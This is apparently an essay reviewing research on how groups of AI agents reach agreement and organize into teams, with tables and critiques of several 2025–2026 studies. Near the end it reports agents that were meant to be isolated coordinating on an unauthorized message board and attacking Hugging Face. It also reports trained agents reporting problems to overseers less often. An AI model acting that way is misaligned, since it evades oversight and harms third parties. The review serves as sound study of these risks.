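Shulman suggested a way for rival superorganisms to verify an agreement. Each would contribute copies to a joint monitoring team inside an open-source program that protected them from tampering. The team could inspect both sides but send only short public messages, and regular resets would stop its members from taking secrets back to their own side. Dai has suggested that different AGIs might instead merge their goals. Both proposals are for systems that do not yet exist, and the parties would first have to agree on terms, including how much weight to give each one's goals.

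The general conclusion that AI systems will integrate more tightly than any human society is therefore poorly supported. Agents with different owners may trade and exchange information much faster than people do, and so come to depend on one another more, but conflicts between their owners will limit what they can decide together.

The argument is much stronger for copies of one model that have the same owner and work toward a shared outcome. They would have fewer reasons to deceive one another than employees do, and their owner could test the model once instead of testing each copy. Such a group could plausibly be more integrated than a human organization of the same size, though it would resemble a single firm or army more than a society of people with separate claims. It might still not do what its owner wants. Patel expects automation to widen the knowledge gap between a firm's executives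 and its shareholders, because AI executives would know almost everything about the firm while shareholders would know no more than they do now.

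## How large a group of AI agents can reach agreement

Copies of one model under one owner may fail to agree on an answer even when they have no reason to deceive one another. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025), in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, tested how many agents can agree when they have no leader and neither of two options is better. Each group had between 10 and 1,000 agents, all running the same model.

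### A choice between two letters

Each agent starts with one of two opinions, labelled k and z, with half the group on each side. A program picks one agent at random and shows it a list of all the others, with a random name and current opinion for each. The prompt describes the others as the agent's friends and asks which opinion it wants to support. The reply becomes the agent's new opinion, and the program picks again. The list leaves out the agent's own opinion and the agent has no memory, so it cannot stick to its earlier opinion.

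After an average of ten updates per agent, groups of 50 agents running on Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in all 20 simulations, while those running on Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-3.5 Turbo reached it in none. Groups running on Llama 3 70B moved toward agreement but did not fully reach it in that time.

The researchers also started with 150 Llama agents and had a program split any group that still disagreed into its two sides. The program kept splitting groups until they were small, and one group of 25 agents agreed quickly. This resembles a village splitting, except that no agent chose to leave.

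### The pull of the majority

The balance of opinion in a group is m, the number of agents on one side minus the number on the other, divided by the size of the group. It is 0 for an even split and 1 when everyone supports the first option. For nearly all the models, the probability that an agent picks the first option closely follows the curve

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

The function tanh rises in an S-shape from −1 to 1. The number β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, measures how strongly the majority influences an agent. An agent is equally likely to choose either side when β is 0, and always joins the larger side when β is very large.

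Physicists use the same curve for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the rest. *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compares a choice with no built-in bias to a magnet with no outside field favouring one direction. The table gives results from the curve for a few values of β.

| β | Chance of joining a 60% majority | Larger side in the long run | Dissenters among 50 | Dissenters among 1,000 |
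|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | about 50% | about 25 | about 500 |
| 1.5 | 65% | 93% | 3.5 | 71 |
| 2 | 69% | 98% | 1.1 | 21 |
| 3.5 | 80% | 99.9% | 0.05 | 0.9 |

A majority can last only if β is above 1. When 60 per cent of a group support k, m is 0.2, and the agents' next choices have an average balance of tanh(0.2β). This is 0.10 when β is 0.5, so the majority shrinks, and 0.38 when β is 2, so it grows. For a very small majority, tanh(βm) is almost exactly βm, which exceeds m only when β is above 1.

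Full agreement requires a stronger pull. When β is well above 1, roughly e^(−2β) of the agents are in the minority at any time, so a group of N agents has about N × e^(−2β) dissenters. That number falls to one when β reaches (ln N)/2, which is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. De Marzo and colleagues get the same approximate threshold by working out when random variation is enough to bring in the last dissenters.

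Below this threshold, a large group agrees only if all its dissenters happen to switch sides at the same time, and the expected wait grows exponentially with the size of the group. Above it, the wait grows very slowly with size. Suppose 1,000 agents always follow the majority, and they start with 500 for k and 500 for z. If the first agent the program picks supports k, it sees 499 others for k and 500 for z, and switches to z. From then on every agent sees a majority for z, so the group agrees once the program has picked each remaining supporter of k. That takes about seven updates per agent, or about nine in a group of 10,000.

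### Critical sizes in models of 2023 and 2024

If β did not vary with group size, a model with a β of 2 could reach full agreement in groups of up to about 55. For most models, however, β fell as groups grew, while the β needed for agreement rose. The two values meet at what De Marzo and colleagues call the critical group size. It was about 30 for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. They found no limit for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in groups of up to 1,000.

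They report that critical size grows exponentially with a model's score on tests of knowledge and reasoning. The trend has large exceptions. The GPT-4o version they tested is a month newer than their GPT-4 Turbo version, but its critical size is less than a tenth as large. They also ran few simulations of the largest groups, and the time 1,000 GPT-4 Turbo agents took to agree comes from a single simulation.

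The critical size depends on the prompt as well as the model. The researchers tried five wordings of the prompt. Two gave Llama 3 70B a very different curve, and one did so for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All ten models in the study date from 2023 or 2024, so its figures are weak evidence about the agents people use now.

### Newer models and a limit of perception

In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin (2026) repeated the measurement with six models, including newer ones. Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 reliably followed even slight majorities, regardless of group size. DeepSeek's chat model had a weaker tendency to follow the majority (β of about 1.9), but this tendency did not decline as groups grew. Itkin reports no critical size for any of the three.

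| Model | De Marzo and colleagues | Itkin |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | about 30 | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | not tested | about 1,600 |
| GPT-4o | about 80 | about 900 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 1,000 | about 1,600 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | none found up to 1,000 | not tested |
| DeepSeek chat, GLM-5.2, Claude Opus 4.8 | not tested | none |

The columns differ mainly because they answer different questions. Itkin's critical size is the point where β falls below 1 and no lasting majority can form. The original's is the point where full agreement becomes impractical, which comes much sooner. GPT-4o reaches the original threshold at 80 agents, with a β of about 2.2, and β has to fall by more than half again before it reaches Itkin's. (Itkin attributes the cut-off of 1 to De Marzo and colleagues, along with a critical size of about 50 for Llama 3, but their April 2025 version has neither.)

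By the stricter standard of full agreement, DeepSeek does have a limit, of about 45 agents at a constant β of 1.9. In a group of 1,000, about 27 agents would be in the minority at any time. A 97 per cent majority is plenty for adopting a convention, but not for a decision that any member can block.

The measurements probably differ too. For GPT-4 Turbo, β would have to drop from about 3.5 at 1,000 agents to 1 at 1,600, which hardly fits the slow decline Itkin reports. Itkin does not claim to match the original sizes, and says the method overestimates β in small groups.

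When the prompt gave GPT-4o the number of agents on each side as well as the list, β no longer fell. Itkin concludes that the limit is one of perception, and that GPT-4o fails to detect a slight majority in a long list but would follow it if it did.

De Marzo and colleagues considered whether poor counting explained why the models followed the majority less as groups grew, and rejected that explanation. They gave the models strings of k's and z's and asked only which letter was more frequent. On nearly balanced strings of 501 letters, GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 80 per cent of the time and GPT-4 Turbo 75 per cent, yet GPT-3.5 Turbo could not follow a majority in groups as small as 20. The team inferred that the social wording of the prompt caused the decline.

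These results conflict less than the two explanations suggest. Itkin found that GPT-4o's performance also held up on long lists when the prompt asked only which opinion was more common. GPT-4o can apparently identify the majority when asked to, but does so less reliably when asked to choose an opinion, so "perception" is a slightly misleading name for the limit. Under either explanation, the remedy is to have a program count the opinions and state the result in one sentence of the prompt. People use vote counts for the same purpose, but they have to trust whoever counts the votes.

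### The comparison with people

De Marzo and colleagues plot humans at a group size of about 200, which they call Dunbar's limit. They conclude that the best models can coordinate in much larger groups than people can without rules and institutions.

The experiment cannot support this claim because no people played the game. Dunbar's number concerns relationships, not joint decisions, and the agents have no relationships. They see one another as random strings of characters, which they do not remember between updates. The agents would look even better against Johnson's threshold of about six for leaderless groups, but the people in the experiments behind that threshold had to solve problems by talking.

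In this game, groups of far more than 200 people might be able to agree. A thousand people who could see one another's choices on a screen and did not care which letter won would probably agree within minutes. Agents may still be faster or more reliable, but finding out would require giving people and agents the same task.

The lack of stakes matters as much as the choice of human figure. People in !Kung camps quarrelled over meat and gifts, while the agents gained nothing from choosing k or z. De Marzo and colleagues used letters because most models were biased toward one option's name, strongly so when the options were "Yes" and "No". With those names, an agent did not always adopt an option that every other agent supported. If a bias toward a word can keep an agent from joining the others, an owner's instruction to hold out for one side could too. The experiment did not measure how many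 such agents a group could include and still agree.

A group of 1,000 agents that all support z is also not very integrated, because its members do not depend on one another and their agreement does not commit them to anything. They have made one joint choice, of the easiest kind, like a crowd settling on which side of a path to walk.

### Agreement on wrong answers

When one answer is correct, following the majority can be harmful. If 1,000 agents start out split 510 to 490 between two answers and all join the larger side, their agreement is no stronger evidence for that answer than the original split.

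Fukushima (2026), in *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding*, studied groups of 32 agents judging whether claims about the climate were true. Each agent wrote a short message in every round but read only some of the others' messages. An agent that had already read r messages read the next one with probability e^(−αr), so agents read less when α was higher.

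Fukushima measured how single agents responded to messages, using 31,824 queries to the small model Llama 3.1 8B. Each message had less influence when an agent read more messages, and on average the agents leaned toward the correct answer before reading any. If they read few messages, this leaning should outweigh a wrong majority. Fukushima therefore predicted, before running any groups, that a wrong consensus would become impossible once agents read fewer than 6.4 of the 31 available messages on average.

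The prediction failed. Even when 75 per cent of the agents started with the correct answer, the correct side won only 28 to 45 per cent of the runs, where winning meant having at least 60 per cent of the agents after eight rounds. Eight rounds were too few to test the exact threshold, but the main problem was the wording of the claims. The model tended to agree with any claim, and the four claims in the main experiment were false. When Fukushima negated the claims, which made them true, the groups still moved toward agreeing with them, which was now correct.

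Once Fukushima accounted for the bias specific to each claim, the measurements from single agents reproduced most of the groups' behavior. The same method matched the outcome in 15 of 16 conditions with a second small model, Qwen3 8B. Tests of single agents on the larger Llama 3.3 70B did not detect the bias toward affirming claims, so it may not affect stronger models.

Reading more messages can make the wrong side more likely to win, which weakens the argument that greater bandwidth helps. When no more than a quarter of the agents started with the correct answer, the wrong side won 75 per cent of runs if agents read about four messages each, and 98 per cent if they read about ten. The 75 per cent figure is uncertain because it comes from only 32 runs, but the rate rose fairly steadily across the levels in between.

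These studies compare agents with people only indirectly, if at all. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, used records of 100 small human groups that had discussed a logic puzzle, which asks which of several cards must be turned over to check a rule about the letters and numbers on them. Shao gave each agent the answer that one human participant had held before the discussion, then let the agents discuss the puzzle.

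About a fifth of the people never posted a message, which makes full agreement hard to measure. Of the 45 human groups in which everyone posted, 51 per cent ended in full agreement. The matching groups of agents, which used a DeepSeek model, did so 85 per cent of the time in chat mode and 96 per cent in reasoning mode. Shao chose this comparison after seeing the results, but a second one, based on the answers people submitted, showed almost the same gap.

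The agents' agreement was a poor guide to whether they were right. Shao replaced the letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern" so the model could not rely on the well-known answer. In reasoning mode, 99 per cent of groups still agreed fully, and 74 per cent of all groups agreed on a wrong answer. But agents do not always agree more than people do. In a small test with five groups of students discussing the ethics of AI in hiring, the agents kept to their assigned opinions more than the students did.

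Shao also hid the agents' messages from one another on the original puzzle. In chat mode, the share of groups reaching full agreement fell from 87 to 31 per cent, so most of the agreement depended on discussion. Discussion also raised the share of groups agreeing on a wrong answer from 5 to 32 per cent. In reasoning mode, 91 per cent of groups agreed fully without seeing messages, compared with 100 per cent when they could see them. Most of those agents had solved the puzzle separately and reached the same answer, as copies of one model often do, so their agreement is very weak evidence of how well they could decide together.

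## Whether working teams of AI agents also need hierarchies

Agents that only have to settle on a letter or an answer can all do the same thing. A working team has to divide a job, pass on half-finished results and fit the pieces together, so its members need to know more about what the others are doing. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes the time this communication takes with a simple model. Suppose each channel between two agents takes a fraction c of each agent's time. If all n agents talk to one another, each spends c(n − 1) of its time communicating. A reporting tree, like a human chain of command, has only n − 1 channels. Each takes time from two agents, so the average agent spends 2c(n − 1)/n of its time communicating.

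The table is based on the assumption that each channel takes 1 per cent of an agent's time. The last two columns show the remaining time as a number of full-time workers.

| Agents | Time spent communicating, all-to-all | Time spent communicating, tree | Workers' time left, all-to-all | Workers' time left, tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 1.8% | 9.1 | 9.8 |
| 50 | 49% | 2.0% | 25.5 | 49.0 |
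| 100 | 99% | 2.0% | 1.0 | 98.0 |

When every agent talks to every other agent, the team does the most work with 50 or 51 agents. Beyond that, each additional agent takes more working time from the others than it adds, and a team of 100 does only as much work as a single agent.

In this model, faster communication only lowers c, which raises the limit on team size but doesn't remove it. If agents needed a tenth as much time per channel, the best size for an all-to-all team would rise to about 500, but a team of 1,001 would still have no time left for work.

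But the tree's 2 per cent is an average. A chief with 99 direct subordinates has 99 channels and is as overloaded as anyone in the all-to-all team. Only a tree with several levels, like human chains of command in which each superior has about six subordinates, keeps the load low for everybody.

### A model trained to run a company

Zarov and colleagues trained a language model, Avalon-M1-Mini, to work in such teams. At the start of a task, a chief agent reads the assignment, makes a plan and hires up to eight specialists, whom it can also fire. It writes a role for each. All the agents run on the same weights, so a "data engineer" and a "reviewer" differ only in what they have read. They post to channels, send direct messages, store documents in a shared archive and can read one another's complete working records.

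The training method was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and becomes more likely to repeat behaviour that scored well. Every agent in a team received the same reward, based on the team's result. A time limit gave the agents a reason to work in parallel.

For the first 80 of 200 training steps, about 1 per cent of the specialists hired for software-building tasks were lead engineers. By the end, the share was 11 per cent, or roughly one lead in a team with eight hires. The leads formed a new middle level that took over part of the chief's supervision. Specialists read the lead's working record 15 times as often as another teammate's. The chief read it 25 times as often as other specialists' records, and checked those other specialists 89 per cent less than it did in teams without a lead.

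These leads were not managers in the usual sense, though. They used their tools for production twice as often as other specialists, and spent only 6.5 per cent of their tool calls on coordination, compared with 31 per cent for the rest. Zarov and colleagues compare the arrangement to software engineer Frederick Brooks's "surgical team", in which one person builds the core of a program and the others support that work. Plans that divided the program among several builders fell from 71 to 36 per cent of the total, while plans with one main builder, testers and reviewers rose from 22 to 49 per cent.

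The increase suggests that teams with leads tended to score better, since training reinforces whatever precedes a high score. It is weaker evidence that agents invent hierarchy unprompted, because Zarov and colleagues gave every team a chief with the power to hire and fire, and the model's training data presumably included a great deal about lead engineers in human companies.

They also found that the share of working time spent on coordination rose from 12 per cent in teams allowed one specialist to 30 per cent in teams allowed eight. The tree formula, with c at about 0.16, accounts for 88 per cent of the variation between team sizes, while the all-to-all formula fits worse than a flat line.

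I would not conclude from this that the teams communicated through a tree. At a c of 0.16, a chief with eight direct channels would need about 130 per cent of its time. Specialists spent at most about 3 per cent of their time dealing with the chief, and in larger teams they came to spend about 12 per cent dealing with one another. The tree formula levels off as teams grow, so it will fit any coordination whose burden also levels off. Zarov and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on counting use of the archive as coordination.

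Specialists gained about a third of a contact for each extra teammate. If every member were in contact with every other, they would gain one contact per extra teammate. In a tree, the average number of contacts stays below two however large the team is. The teams had at most nine members, so it is unclear whether the growth would stop in larger teams. If it continued, each member of a team of 100 would have more than 30 contacts.

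### How much the organization adds

A team of nine agents also produces far more text than one agent, so a higher score may reflect extra computing rather than good organization. Zarov and colleagues tested this in two ways. They made a single agent keep working until it had written as much as the team. They also had eight agents work without any contact, then had a copy of the model pick their best answer.

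| Test | One agent | Chief and up to eight specialists | One agent, as much text as the team | Eight separate agents and a selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proofs (IMO-ProofBench-Advanced) | 23.8% | 39.0% | 38.8% | 34.8% |
| Professional work (JobBench) | 21.4% | 37.0% | 33.0% | 25.2% |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Internal) | 19.3% | 28.0% | 20.7% | 35.8% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 48.3% | 41.6% | 42.7% | 49.4% |

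On the 11 tests where the team beat a single agent, letting the single agent work longer recovered about four fifths of the gain. Eight agents working separately came within a point of the team on average across 14 tests. Communication helped a lot with professional work, where someone has to combine different parts, but it hurt in web research, where one lucky search may be enough and a selector can recognize the answer.

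The team's clearest advantage was speed. Zarov and colleagues calculated, assuming fixed reading and writing speeds, that it needed about a third as long as the single agent that wrote as much, and a little over half as long as the separate agents. Radner's work on human organizations would suggest this result. More members did not always help. In a test lasting up to 12 hours, teams with two or four specialists finished slightly ahead of a single agent, but teams with eight finished slightly behind.

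As a worrying side effect of the training, agents reported problems to human overseers less and less in two of three test scenarios, although they continued to refuse harmful actions.

A shared reward also did not always make the agents trust one another. In one game, eight agents each chose between a guaranteed payment and a larger one that was paid only if at least six of them chose it. The share who took the risk fell from 98 to 56 per cent over training. In another game, agents could contribute to a common fund. They gave 94 to 97 per cent of their money when they could punish those who gave little, but without punishment they were giving only about half by the end of training. These agents were copies of one model, but each had its own payoff. Rules and enforcement may therefore matter in AI teams for the same reason they matter among people, even where communication is easy.

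### Other tests of central control

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared five ways of arranging AI agents across 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. One was a single agent. In the other four, agents worked separately, reported to a central coordinator, debated as equals, or had both a coordinator and direct contact with one another. Each arrangement had the same tools and a similar computing budget. The teams were small, and the paper's regression covered one to four agents.

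A central coordinator raised performance by 80.8 per cent on financial analysis, where agents could study filings, news and operations in parallel. Teams of equals did almost as well, gaining 74.5 per cent. On a planning task set in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by as much as 70.0 per cent when the agents worked separately. One agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and make the object. A coordinated team split these jobs among different agents, although only the crafting was necessary. Averaged over all tasks, teams performed 0.3 per cent worse than single agents.

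The strongest figure for central control is less impressive than it sounds. Kim and colleagues estimate that errors were amplified 17.2 times in teams of separate agents and 4.4 times in teams with a coordinator. These numbers come from an analysis of the text agents produced and measure the extra work caused by coordination failures, not the number of wrong answers. Teams of separate agents failed 63 per cent of tasks on average, about 1.2 times the 53 per cent failure rate of a single agent. Error amplification also did not predict performance once the researchers took other measures of coordination into account.

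The separate agents were also at a disadvantage because the program that collected their answers joined them together without comparing them. Zarov and colleagues' separate agents, which had a selector, did nearly as well as a full organization. Some of the apparent benefit of hierarchy may therefore come from checking the results once at the end.

*OrgAgent* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence for a chain of command. It compares the same set of agents arranged as equals and as a company with separate levels for planning, execution and final checks. The company did better in seven of nine combinations of model and test, and used 46 to 79 per cent less text in all nine. With one model, it raised the score on a reading test from 31 to 63. However, the planning level could use only one or two agents for the main work, while the team of equals always used everyone, so the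 savings may come as much from leaving agents out as from putting some above others.

Two further studies found that teams can become too large. In *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Sander, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested teams of one, three, five and seven agents on command-line tasks. Each agent read summaries from those before it and could send work back for correction. When the model was capable enough for a team to help, results were best with five agents. They declined with seven, partly because agents ran out of time.

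Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, varied the number of agents building web applications from 1 to 32. The amount of text per agent was lowest at around eight agents. This is weak evidence for an ideal team size, because text per agent doesn't measure how good the applications were, and it can fall while total text rises. If one agent built an application with 15,000 tokens and eight built the same one with 80,000, the average would fall to 10,000 while the total rose more than fivefold. In the experiments, total text kept increasing with the number of agents.

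These figures of five and eight aren't directly comparable to Johnson's threshold of six for people, because they measure different things and the best size varied by task, even for a single model. Avalon-M1-Mini was still improving at eight specialists on professional work, but did best with two on a set of hard programming problems.

### Putting together what a hundred agents know

Most of these tasks would fit in one agent's context window. A team becomes necessary when no single member can hold all the information. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to recreate that situation in *SILO-BENCH*. They divided data among 2 to 100 agents and asked the group to compute something from all of it, such as the largest number or a fully sorted list. The agents could choose whom to contact and what to share. The group succeeded completely only if every agent gave the right answer.

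The simplest tasks need little communication, because one agent can collect a result from each of the others and announce the answer. Success stayed above 40 per cent on these tasks even with 100 agents. On the hardest tasks, where any agent might need information from any other, success fell to zero in groups of 50 or more. The best of the three models succeeded 36.9 per cent of the time overall.

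The agents often chose a sensible pattern of communication but then combined the information wrongly. On the simplest tasks, the best model scored 88 per cent on a measure that gives credit for partly correct answers, but only 62 per cent when answers had to be exactly right. A better chain of command would not teach an agent to combine reports correctly, but it might help indirectly by giving each agent fewer reports to combine at once. All three models were open models, and newer ones have since surpassed them, so the zero is unlikely to be a lasting limit.

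### When agents choose their own roles

Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, reaches what looks like the opposite conclusion. The study covers about 25,000 task runs with 4 to 256 agents, and its main comparison involves four ways of organizing a group:

| Arrangement | Who decides what each agent does | What agents see before they work | Quality in a pilot with 8 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
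| Coordinator | One agent | The coordinator's instructions | 0.640 |
| Sequence | Each agent, in a fixed order | The finished work of all earlier agents | 0.724 |
| Broadcast | Each agent | What the others say they intend to do | 0.510 |
| Shared memory | Each agent, all at once | Roles from past tasks | 0.503 |

In a larger test with 16 agents, the sequence scored higher than the coordinator, by 14 per cent with one model and 12 per cent with two others. In what Dochkina calls self-organization, agents in the sequence invented roles for each task and sometimes chose to contribute nothing.

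But the most self-organized group, in which everyone acted at once, did worst, and the coordinator beat it by 27 per cent. The winning groups followed an order that Dochkina imposed. Their agents also had much better information, because each could read everything that came before, while agents under the coordinator worked in parallel without seeing one another's results. A coordinator who passed finished work from one agent to the next might have come much closer to the winning groups.

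Working in sequence takes more reading and more time as the group grows. The second agent reads one piece of work, the third reads two, and the last of 16 reads 15, for a total of 120 readings. This total equals the number of pairs of agents, so 256 agents would need 32,640 readings. The agents also have to wait their turn. If each takes a minute, 16 agents need 16 minutes in sequence, but only about two minutes if a coordinator plans first and then everyone works at once.

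The runs with up to 256 agents do not show that self-organization avoids these problems. They used simple tasks in a single field, and 64 agents already scored 0.964 out of 1, which left little room for improvement. With 256 agents, the score was 0.967 and about 45 per cent of the agents did nothing. Dochkina also made up the tasks and had language models grade the answers, so the scores may not carry over to real work.

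The two sides therefore disagree more about who should design the structure than about whether a team needs one. Avalon-M1-Mini had an imposed chief but learned to appoint leads, while Dochkina's agents had an imposed order but chose their own roles. Neither study found that a large group does well when everyone acts at once without guidance. How much choice agents should have seems to depend on their capability. In one of Dochkina's comparisons, free choice of roles improved a stronger model's work by 3.5 per cent but worsened a weaker model's by 9.6 per cent.

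The role of authority is still disputed. In Dochkina's sequence, later agents learn from earlier ones, but no agent can command another. Kim and colleagues' teams of equals also beat teams with a coordinator on web research and office tasks. There is fairly good evidence that working agents benefit from limits on who reads what and from someone checking the results. The evidence that one agent needs standing power over the others is much weaker. Human chains of command also deal with shirking and disputes over who gets what, but most of these experiments gave agents no separate interests that could lead to such disputes.

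### What a head count leaves out

The controlled experiments involve far fewer agents than the largest deployments. According to Zarov and colleagues, OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once in the group that produced its final proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow.

That number is compatible with very different degrees of integration. If 10,000 agents each attempt a proof alone and a program checks the results, they are hardly integrated. If each proves a step that others need, they depend on one another closely, and someone has to decide which steps are worth proving. The agents could work under a chain of command with several layers, or without any layers if they shared an archive in which they could find what they needed.

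Investigators know more about the contact between agents in the July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, or about 58 per agent. About 700 of them joined the attack. The agents therefore acted together less than their total number suggests, but more than the official design, which allowed no contact, would suggest.

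The volume of messages is not a good measure either, because an agent could have posted often and read very little of what the others wrote. If the 70,000 items averaged 200 tokens, reading them all would take 14 million tokens, far more than a million-token context window can hold.

A better test of dependence is to cut off communication and see how much worse the group does. Zarov and colleagues' comparison of teams with separate agents comes close to this. Working separately lowered their small teams' scores by less than a point on average but by about 12 points on professional work, so the same agents depended on one another much more in some jobs than in others. For a deployment of 10,000 agents, the equivalent comparison would be with 10,000 separate attempts and a selector that picks from them at the end. To test joint decisions as well, researchers could give different parts of the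 group conflicting evidence and see whether they settle on one plan or pursue several.
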